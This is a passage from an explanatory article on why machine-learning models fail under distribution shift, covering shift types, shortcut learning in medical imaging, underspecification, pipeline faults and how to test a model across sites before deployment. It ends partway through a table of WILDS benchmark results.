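# Why machine-learning systems fail in new environments, and how operators control the environment instead

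## What changes when a model meets a new environment

A machine-learning model that recognises things in images or predicts an outcome from a record learns from examples collected under particular conditions, such as at two hospitals, with one make of camera, over one summer. When the model is used elsewhere, it often makes more mistakes than it did in its developers' tests. Researchers call the cause *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model's *operating environment* is the set of conditions in which it is used, including the place, the light, the weather, the equipment, the people involved and how they work.

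The problem is long-standing, and larger models have not removed it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large pretrained models behind many current products, still lists distribution shift as a source of unacceptable errors. Developers can change the model to fit the environment, and operators can control the environment so that the model works in it. Much of the practical difficulty is deciding how much of each to do.

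### What a test score promises

In supervised learning every example is a pair: an input x, such as an image or a patient's record, and the correct answer y, such as "pedestrian" or "developed sepsis". A *loss function* puts a number on how bad the model's answer f(x) is when the correct answer is y. Training adjusts the model until the average loss over the n training examples is as small as the procedure can make it:

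(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call this average the *empirical risk*. The developer wants to minimise the *risk*, which is the expected loss over every case the source could produce, each weighted by its probability P(x, y). Nobody can collect the whole population, so developers minimise the empirical risk and hope to come close to minimising the risk, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

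A model can have a low training loss and still fail on new data. A program that memorised every training image and its label would score perfectly on those images but have to guess at any others. Developers therefore hold back a *test set* that they don't use in training. If the test examples come from the same source as the training data, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the whole population, with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n) for n examples. With 10,000 examples, the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, with about 95% confidence.

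The promise covers only data from that source. A developer who collects ten times as many daytime images will know the daytime error rate more precisely but will learn nothing more about the error rate at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the premise that training, test and operating data all come from one distribution. In notation, the premise is P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y), which is also how *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift.

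To handle a new environment, a training method has to assume that some part of the data distribution stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case of a cat-and-dog classifier for which the photographs stay exactly the same while every label flips. The inputs alone don't reveal the change, and no training method could prepare for it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

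P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y∣x) = P(y) · P(x∣y)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y∣x) how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) is the share of cases with each answer, and P(x∣y) describes what inputs with a given answer look like. Shifts are named according to which of these factors changes. Several examples in the table come from Hodge and colleagues and from Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

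| Kind of shift | In words | In notation | Vision example | Prediction example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs change in kind or proportion; the correct answer for a given input does not | P(x) changes, P(y∣x) stays | A detector trained on daytime images runs at night | A risk model trained on younger patients scores older ones |
| Label shift | The proportions of the correct answers change; each class looks the same as before | P(y) changes, P(x∣y) stays | Early cancer appears in 5% of training images and 1% of images in routine use | A disease is rarer at the second hospital but has the same symptoms |
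| Concept shift | The same input now calls for a different answer | P(y∣x) changes, even if P(x) stays | A factory tightens its tolerance, and a scratch that used to pass is now a defect | Doctors redefine sepsis, and the same record gets a different label |

Covariate shift can harm a model because the model only approximates P(y∣x), and training improves that approximation only where there are training examples. A pedestrian in a dark image is still a pedestrian, so the shift to night would not harm a model with the right P(y∣x) for every possible input. But a model trained only on daytime images may be badly wrong in the dark because training never penalized those errors, or it may depend on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the answer in the training data but does not elsewhere.

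If no training input resembles x, then P_train(y∣x) is undefined at x, so one cannot say whether it has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by using optimal transport to pair inputs from the old and new environments so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. It then compares the distributions of answers within each pair.

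*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and the model needs later training to adapt, possibly on newly labelled examples. A monitor that checks only the inputs will miss concept shift if P(x) has not changed. The sepsis entry in the table is a real case. Butler and colleagues describe how the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, which changed who counted as a sepsis patient. They also note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

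Authors use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues apply "concept shift" when classes appear that the training data lacked, such as a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, while Hodge and colleagues use a new class to illustrate label shift. Butler and colleagues add a further type in which P(y) stays the same but P(x∣y) changes, as when the same disease looks different on another scanner. The pure types are partly a teaching device, because Butler and colleagues judge joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare.

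Investigators also cannot identify the cause from the statistical pattern alone. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs are distributed differently. The investigators treat this as covariate shift and reweight the data to match, with little effect. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

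### One detector, by day and by night

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of day images and 70% of night images, and let q be the share of images that cameras take at night. Its overall accuracy is then

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.70 × q = 0.95 − 0.25q

The detector scores 92.5% when q is 10% and 80% when q is 60%. The model has not changed, and its high daytime score and low nighttime score are the same in both cases.

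The formula is a simple case of the general description of shifts in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten benchmark datasets. *WILDS* treats all data as a mixture of domains (hospitals, cameras, regions), each with its own fixed distribution, and lets the weights of the domains differ between training and use. A single overall score therefore depends partly on how the test images were chosen. Separate scores for each condition are more useful in a new environment, because an operator who knows the local value of q can use them to calculate the overall score there. One of the WILDS models, which classifies land use from satellite images, is right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, and an average of the two would not help someone who needs a map of Africa. A domain with zero weight in the data is a worse problem, because there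 is no score for it at all.

Real detectors also do worse at night, though the measured gap is smaller than in the invented example. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) took two pedestrian detectors trained on daytime street images from European cities and tested them on day and night images from the same dataset. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine levels of tolerance for false alarms. This share rose from 14% by day to 20% at night for Pedestron, and from 15% to 19% for YOLO26. Further training on real night images lowered the night figures to 14% and 16%, so most of the gap came from the lack of night examples in training rather than from darkness itself, at least on this dataset.

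Other studies point in the same direction. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that detection by day-trained models collapsed at night and recovered when the training set included night images, in an experiment that controlled for the amount of data. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the smaller detector reached a mean average precision of 31.8% at night when trained only on day images, and its score rose steadily as real night images were added to the training set. Night may also be harder than bad weather. In the example images in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector still finds large vehicles in fog and is least stable after dark, although a few images are weak evidence for a ranking.

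A shift in the data does not always reduce a model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues left some candidate datasets out of their benchmark because accuracy did not fall appreciably, including one for recognizing objects in driving images from different locations. A difference in the data is therefore a reason to measure the model's accuracy, but it does not establish that the model will fail.

### One risk score, at two levels of prevalence

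In the second example, a risk score raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have a disease (its *sensitivity*) and raises no alarm for 90% of those who do not (its *specificity*). A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease adopts the score, followed by a clinic where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
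| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 90% |

The share of alarms that are correct is the *positive predictive value*. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives it from Bayes' theorem as a function of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

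Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence, and in this example overall accuracy also stays the same. A report that gave only those three figures would therefore not show the change. The clinic's staff would notice it within a week, because five alarms in six would be false. A score that never raised an alarm would classify 98% of the clinic's patients correctly.

The probabilities a model attaches to its answers become inaccurate in the same way. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found, across 30 medical image tasks, that a change in prevalence makes those probabilities miscalibrated, the threshold for acting on them unsuitable, and the performance scores from development unreliable. If the hospital's model correctly gives a patient a 50% risk, a patient at the clinic with the same readings has a risk of about 7.5%, assuming only the prevalence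 differs.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes RARE25, a 2025 competition to detect neoplasia, or early abnormal growth, in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The organisers gave teams 3,095 images, about 5% of which showed neoplasia. They scored the final entries with 100 normal images for each abnormal one, to match routine surveillance. Several of the eleven finalists separated the two classes well overall, but most had a low positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. One team's model classified 97.25% of the team's own held-out images correctly, but at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the neoplasia, only about 9% of its alarms were correct.

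Another team measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but 0.771 on a separate development set. This measure reflects how well a model ranks abnormal images above normal ones. It does not depend on prevalence, so something else must have caused the fall. The training images came from two Dutch centres, while the organisers' private sets came from twelve, and Jaspers and colleagues point to differences between centres and imaging conditions.

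The weak point of the calculation in the table is its assumption of pure label shift. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports that the share of correct biopsy recommendations would rise from 29% at an assumed cancer prevalence of 5% to 95% at a prevalence of 70%, but states that these estimates do not establish performance on a different spectrum of cases. A low-prevalence clinic usually sees a different spectrum. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients tend to be sicker and have often been referred by a general practitioner, whereas primary care patients are earlier in the course of the disease. Milder cases are presumably harder to detect, in which case sensitivity would also drop and 16% would be optimistic.

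### The responses open to an operator

When a model fails verification, Hodge and colleagues recommend that its developers either gather more data or redefine what the component has to do. An operator can broaden the training data by having developers include examples from more of the conditions in which the system will run, or adapt the model using data from the new site. The operator can also narrow the environment, either by running the system only within stated conditions, called its *operational design domain*, or by altering the surroundings until the model works in them.

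## Finding the reason a model fails in a new place

The cause of the failure determines which of these responses will help. For example, more training images will not repair a broken data feed, and recalibrating the scanner will not help a model that has learned to recognise the hospital. The table lists five causes. Several can operate at once, and some tests are sensitive to more than one cause, so an investigator usually needs to combine tests.

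| Cause | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of the new conditions | Errors concentrate in conditions that training covered thinly or not at all | Add labelled examples from the new conditions and, as a control, the same number from the old ones |
| A shortcut | High scores on held-out data from the training sites, much lower ones elsewhere | Swap or remove the suspected cue and leave the rest of the input alone |
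| Underspecification, where many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere | Copies of the model with equal test scores disagree at the new site | Retrain several times and change only the random seed |
| A changed sensor or data pipeline | Particular inputs change abruptly, or only on certain devices | Send the same case through the old and the new equipment or software |
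| Changed practice | The model disagrees with the local labels on inputs that look familiar | Have the same people relabel cases from both sites under one rule |

### Too few examples of the new conditions

Training images from a few places show only a few backgrounds, viewing angles and kinds of light. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much this hurts a model's performance, using pictures from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, all in one region so that the animals and plants stayed much the same. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on images those ten had taken on other days and on images from nine cameras not used in training.

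The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of images from familiar cameras and 41% of images from unfamiliar ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. This narrowed the gap from 22 to 12 percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high for the unfamiliar cameras.

Beery and colleagues checked some other explanations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably does not account for the drop in accuracy. More images from the same cameras hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped images from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although the team expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. A developer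 who goes from two sites to five may therefore see no benefit and wrongly conclude that variety doesn't matter.

The pedestrian detectors that George and colleagues tested at night are a clearer case of shortage, because further training on night images removed most of the gap. But this test does not distinguish a shortage from a shortcut. Training on examples from a new site also weakens any shortcut, because the cue no longer predicts the answer in those examples.

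A model can lose more accuracy when it is moved to another region than when it is moved to another camera. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the backgrounds change and the images include species missing from the model's training data. Researchers are still working on the problem. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a wildlife model meant to cope with a change of region, and tests it on the 2018 images and one other dataset.

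### Shortcuts, and why training selects them

Suppose a model has to separate sick from healthy patients, and half the patients are sick. Each image contains a true sign of the disease, which matches the correct label in 85% of cases at every site. It also contains a cue with no medical meaning, such as the style of a marker on the film, which matches the label in 95% of training cases but only 50% of cases at the new site. The sign and the cue are wrong independently of each other.

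| Correct answers per 1,000 cases | Training site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the cue | 950 | 500 |
| Model that follows the true sign | 850 | 850 |

Training lowers the average loss on the training cases. On those cases, following the cue produces 50 errors per 1,000 and following the sign produces 150, so the model learns to follow the cue.

A model can of course use both, but that doesn't rescue it. When the cue and the sign disagree at the training site, the cue is right with probability

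(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 77%

The best possible model for the training site therefore follows the cue in every disagreement, so it gives the same yes-or-no answers as a model that never learned the sign. At the new site, the cue is right in only 15% of disagreements. This model is 10 percentage points more accurate than one that follows the sign at the training site, but 35 points less accurate at the new one. When the cue and the sign agree, its confidence is about 99%, which matches its accuracy at the training site, but only 85% of those answers are right at the new site.

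The usual safeguards don't help here. A held-out test set from the training site would lead a developer to pick the model that does worse at the new site, and with ten times as many cases from the training site, the cue would still be right in 95% of them. Adding training cases from places like the new site does help. If they make up a share m of the training data, the cue is right in 0.95 − 0.45m of all training cases, which drops below the sign's 0.85 once m exceeds about 22%.

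That calculation assumes that the model cannot detect which site an image came from. If it can, it may keep using the cue at the first site but use the sign at the second, which makes its behaviour at a third site hard to predict. Researchers developed invariant training, which looks for relations that hold at every training site, partly to prevent this.

### The pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

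For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They found that models could tell almost perfectly which site an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images, so the site was a strong cue for pneumonia.

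The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Training data | New images from the training hospital(s) | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

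Much of the pooled model's 0.931 score in its own hospitals comes from telling the two hospitals apart, which makes it appear far better than the other models. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the models trained on a single hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861.

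The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

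The pneumonia models could recognise the hospital, but that does not prove they used it to predict pneumonia. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the two scores moved far apart, and they also diverged when the team reversed the imbalance.

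A model trained only on one hospital's own patients can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

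### COVID-19 models and the limits of external testing

In early datasets for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, largely from figures in scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH archive. Any difference between the sources, medical or not, predicted the label perfectly.

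The models did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of that performance on images from a Spanish region. The team then trained models on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. Those models also did well on their own data and poorly on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations before they attributed the failure to shortcuts. Simpler models showed the same gap, so excess complexity was not the reason. Another possibility was concept shift, in which a positive label might have meant different things in the two sets of images. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of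 COVID-19. The gap remained, which is evidence against concept shift.

To find the cues, the team then mapped the image regions that most affected the model's answer. The maps often highlighted left-right markers and image edges. Such maps can mislead, so the team also edited the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose in the image that received the positive image's marker and fell in the other. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image, which imitates a difference in how patients stand, also raised the predicted odds.

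Some shortcuts also survive a test at a new hospital. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a model could use it and score well in both. Models could also reliably detect a patient's sex in each. Zech and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model for collapsed lung learns to spot the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. It could perform well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients for whom a diagnosis matters. DeGrave's team concludes that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of disease. The models lost half their performance on external data, which supports part of this claim, but the team did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts.

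A developer can also search the data for shortcuts before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If one of them can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers detected both cues in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, from the same Spanish research group that supplied DeGrave's team with positive images. A clean result applies only to the cues tested, and it may no longer hold once a developer adds negative images from another archive.

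### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes failures that occur when the training data favours no particular solution, unlike in the cue example, where it favours the cue. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training environment. Those models may behave differently elsewhere, and which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting weights.

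Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. If infections grow by 0.1 a day, then β = 0.3 with D = 5 days fits, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20 days. In the standard epidemic model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second, and more precise early counts couldn't show which forecast is right.

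For image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the altered images.

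This spread distinguishes underspecification from the other causes. If the training data forces every model towards the same shortcut, the retrained copies should all fail in much the same way. If their results vary widely, the data did not determine which solution the model would learn. Fixing a forced shortcut can reduce accuracy at the training site, as in the cue example, where a model that stops using the cue loses 10 points. Where the procedure is underspecified, some of the equally good models already behave well elsewhere, so a developer may be able to select or train for one without losing any accuracy at the training site.

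D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in two medical systems. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease gave similar results on the camera types used in training, but more varied results on a new type. That comparison rests on 287 images from the new camera. The team also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The versions scored almost equally on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts for different versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time stamps did equally well on ordinary data.

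### Large pretrained models

D'Amour's team tested whether a model relies less on shortcuts when it is first trained on a vast general collection of images. They used Big Transfer (BiT), an image model pretrained on a collection called JFT-300M, and fine-tuned 30 copies of the same pretrained model, meaning that they trained each copy further on the task at hand. Pretraining raised average accuracy but didn't make individual copies predictable. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for a smaller standard network. On images with altered contrast it was 46.2%, compared with 9.1%, but the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points, more than double that of the smaller network.

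The language model BERT gave a similar result. The team pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. When the fine-tuned models judged how similar two sentences are, their scores all correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. Their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied much more. The correlation between their associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The pretraining seed affected the results as well as the fine-tuning seed, so everyone who builds on one published model may inherit the same shortcut.

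These models date from 2020 or earlier, and BERT's 340 million parameters are few by current standards, so the figures do not apply to the models of 2026. They do show that large-scale pretraining does not always prevent shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that shortcut learning is not confined to particular model designs and that more data does not necessarily fix it. An operator who adapts a large model usually lacks the resources to repeat the pretraining, but can repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds and run the marker-swap test on each copy.

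### Changed sensors and data pipelines

A model can also fail because its inputs no longer describe the world in the same way. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case nothing about the users has changed. The recorded numbers can be identical in both cases.

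The distinction also affects estimates of how badly the model is doing. When recent labels are missing, analysts often take older labelled cases and give more weight to those that resemble the current inputs. Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and compared the estimated F1 score with the real one. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of leavers caught. The reweighting method was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the matching had failed. In the second situation, simply assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate, with an error of 0.09. Another method, which assumes that the records changed and the customers did not, was off by 0.05 when the matching had failed and by 0.41 when behaviour had changed.

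The investigator needs evidence about the equipment or the software to tell the two situations apart. Useful records show when each data table was last updated, how many users the system failed to match, and which device took each image. The most direct check is to photograph the same object with both cameras, or run the same raw record through both versions of the software. Any difference in the model's answers then comes from the measurement.

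### Changed practice

Labels and records reflect how people work, which varies from place to place. At Mount Sinai, Zech's team labelled an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Part of the 34.2% rate may therefore reflect the labelling rule. A model moved between such sites can appear to make errors because the sites use different definitions.

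In the kidney model, hospital practice changes what an input means. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood that is measured each morning in most patients as part of a routine panel. When staff are worried about a patient, they measure it at other hours too. The time of a test therefore reflects what the staff already suspect, and a hospital with a different routine would test at the same times for other reasons. Outside medicine, Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past use, temperature and humidity. These models fail as renewable energy spreads, because the same weather no longer implies the same demand.

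Relabelling a sample from both sites under one rule shows how much of the performance gap comes from differences in how the sites define the labels. It does not show whether an input, such as a time stamp, means something different at each site. To find that out, the investigator has to ask staff why they record the values they do, or change the input and see whether the model's output changes.

### Why a shift need not cause failure

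A shift harms a model only if it affects something the model uses. In the cue example, a model that uses the true sign is right in 85% of cases at both sites, regardless of the cue. The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. Leest and colleagues point out that a failure that empties a group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in updating one other input might do serious damage.

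A model can also fail when the visible shift is small. In the example, half the patients are sick, so the cue and the sign each point to disease in half of the images at both sites. Someone who compared the sites one feature at a time would find no difference, even though the accuracy of the model that follows the cue has fallen from 95% to 50%. The change appears only in how often the cue and the sign agree, which falls from 81.5% of images to 50%.

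The effect also depends on the task. Beery's team gave the same camera-trap images to detectors, which only have to find an animal and draw a box around it. Their mean average precision, a standard score for detection, dropped from about 77% at familiar locations to about 71% at new ones. When the team scored each short burst of pictures by whether its most confident detection was correct, the scores were about 85% in both places. Naming the species in the same pictures produced more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. An operator could therefore use such a system to discard empty pictures in places where a biologist could not use it to count species.

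Some apparent successes are weak evidence. The two pneumonia models that were each trained at a single hospital showed no statistically significant loss of performance in Indiana, but the test had only 39 positive images and could have missed a considerable loss. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

### Tracing a shift to its source

In a working system, the model is one of many components, which are often run by different teams. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose mapping which quantities depend on which others, inside the system and in the outside world. They then suggest asking, in order, which subsystem the change started in, which component of that subsystem could have caused it, and, if no component did, whether a known change in the outside world can explain it.

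The map helps because a change in one part of it affects the parts downstream. Suppose the recorded activity of a service's users falls. If the users are also younger than before, and people of each age behave as they used to, the change in age explains the fall. If the mix of ages is the same, something between age and recorded activity has changed, and the investigator looks there, starting with the software. The proposal has not been tested, and it depends on the map's arrows being correct. It allows for an investigation to end without an answer if neither a fault nor a known outside event explains the change.

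When a model fails at a new site, it makes sense to check the equipment and software first, because this needs no new labels or training and a fault there spoils every later test. Retraining on records with failed matches, for instance, would teach the streaming service's model that many active listeners have no activity. Relabelling a sample comes next, since without agreed labels nobody can tell how much performance has dropped. Swapping suspected cues requires only the existing model and some edited inputs, whereas the seed test requires several training runs. Collecting data from the new site is usually the most expensive step, and the earlier tests help to decide what to collect. If the model follows a marker on the film, the developer needs images of both sick and healthy patients with each kind of marker. More images with the old pairing of marker and illness would only strengthen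 the model's reliance on the marker.

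## Measuring the loss of accuracy before deployment

Most of the tests in the previous section explain a failure after somebody has noticed it. To find a failure before the model affects any patients or drivers, an operator needs to test the model on data that differ from the training data in the same way the new site's data will. In medical research, *external validation* means testing a finished model on data from a site that was not involved in its development.

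### Dividing the data

A common way to make a test set is to set aside a random sample of the labelled examples. This can put near-copies of one example in both the training and test sets. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so one frame of a deer may be used for training and the next, taken a second later, for testing. A model that had memorised the first frame would get the second one right. Several X-rays of one patient cause the same problem.

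Developers can estimate the loss of accuracy before deployment by splitting the data according to what will change when the model is in use, such as the year or the hospital. If the model will stay at the same hospital, they train on earlier years and test on the most recent one. If it will move to other hospitals, they train on some hospitals and test on the rest. With only five hospitals, they can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every hospital. The five scores come from five slightly different models, and none of these is the final model, which the developers train on all the data.

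| Test data | What the score measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the development data | Accuracy on more cases from the same sites and period | Accuracy anywhere else |
| The latest months at the development sites | Whether accuracy there survives changes in season, software and practice | Accuracy at other sites |
| Whole sites kept out of training | Accuracy at those sites | Accuracy at a site unlike them |
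| A labelled sample from the target site | Accuracy at the target, within a margin | Accuracy in seasons and rare conditions that the sample missed |
| A silent run, in which the model scores live cases at the target but staff do not see the scores | Accuracy on the live data feed | How staff will respond to the alarms |

If developers use a held-out site to choose between versions of a model, the chosen version's score there becomes too favourable, because they picked the version that happened to do well at that site. For the final test, they need another site that they haven't used for training or selection.

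### How much a small sample can show

Suppose an operator labels 200 cases from the target site and the model is right on 85% of them. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

so the true accuracy probably lies between 80% and 90%. This is precise enough to show that a model with 95% accuracy at home has lost something, but not to distinguish 85% from 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

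The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 cases are frames from 20 bursts, and the model gets either every frame in a burst right or every frame wrong, they count as only 20 independent cases and the margin grows to about 16 points.

A random sample may include too few patients with a rare disease to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. If 5% of patients have the disease, a random sample of 200 includes about ten who are ill. A model that finds eight of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%. The operator can instead select 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, which reduces the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% to about 8 percentage points. The operator can then use the local prevalence to calculate the share of alarms that are correct. However, a hospital finds ill patients through its own records, so the sample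 leaves out those its doctors missed.

### The average and the worst site

Suppose a developer tests a model at five sites and measures accuracies of 91%, 88%, 90%, 72% and 86%. The fourth site has an error rate of 28%, about three times that of the best site, but the average accuracy is 85.4%, which sounds acceptable. Pooling the cases can hide the problem further. If the fourth site supplies only 5% of the cases and the others supply equal shares of the rest, the pooled accuracy is 87.9%. The developer should therefore report the worst site's accuracy beside the average, along with the number of cases from each site.

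One site will always score lowest, and a small gap may be due to chance. If all five sites had a true accuracy of 85% and 200 test cases each, the lowest score would average about 82%. A score of 72% is too low to be due to chance.

These results are a poor basis for predicting accuracy at a sixth site. If the five sites were a random sample and accuracy across sites roughly followed a bell curve, the 95% range for accuracy at the next site would be about 62% to 100%. More cases from the same five sites would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sites.

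### Ten benchmark datasets

The WILDS benchmark applies this kind of split to ten datasets. For most, Koh and colleagues kept whole domains, such as cameras, hospitals or countries, out of training. For others, they looked for the group on which the model did worst. All scores in the table except the correlation are percentages.

| Task | What is new or different in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Test score |
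|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap pictures | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Countries, worse of urban and rural areas | Correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in field images | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
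| Genetic treatment of cells in microscope images | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
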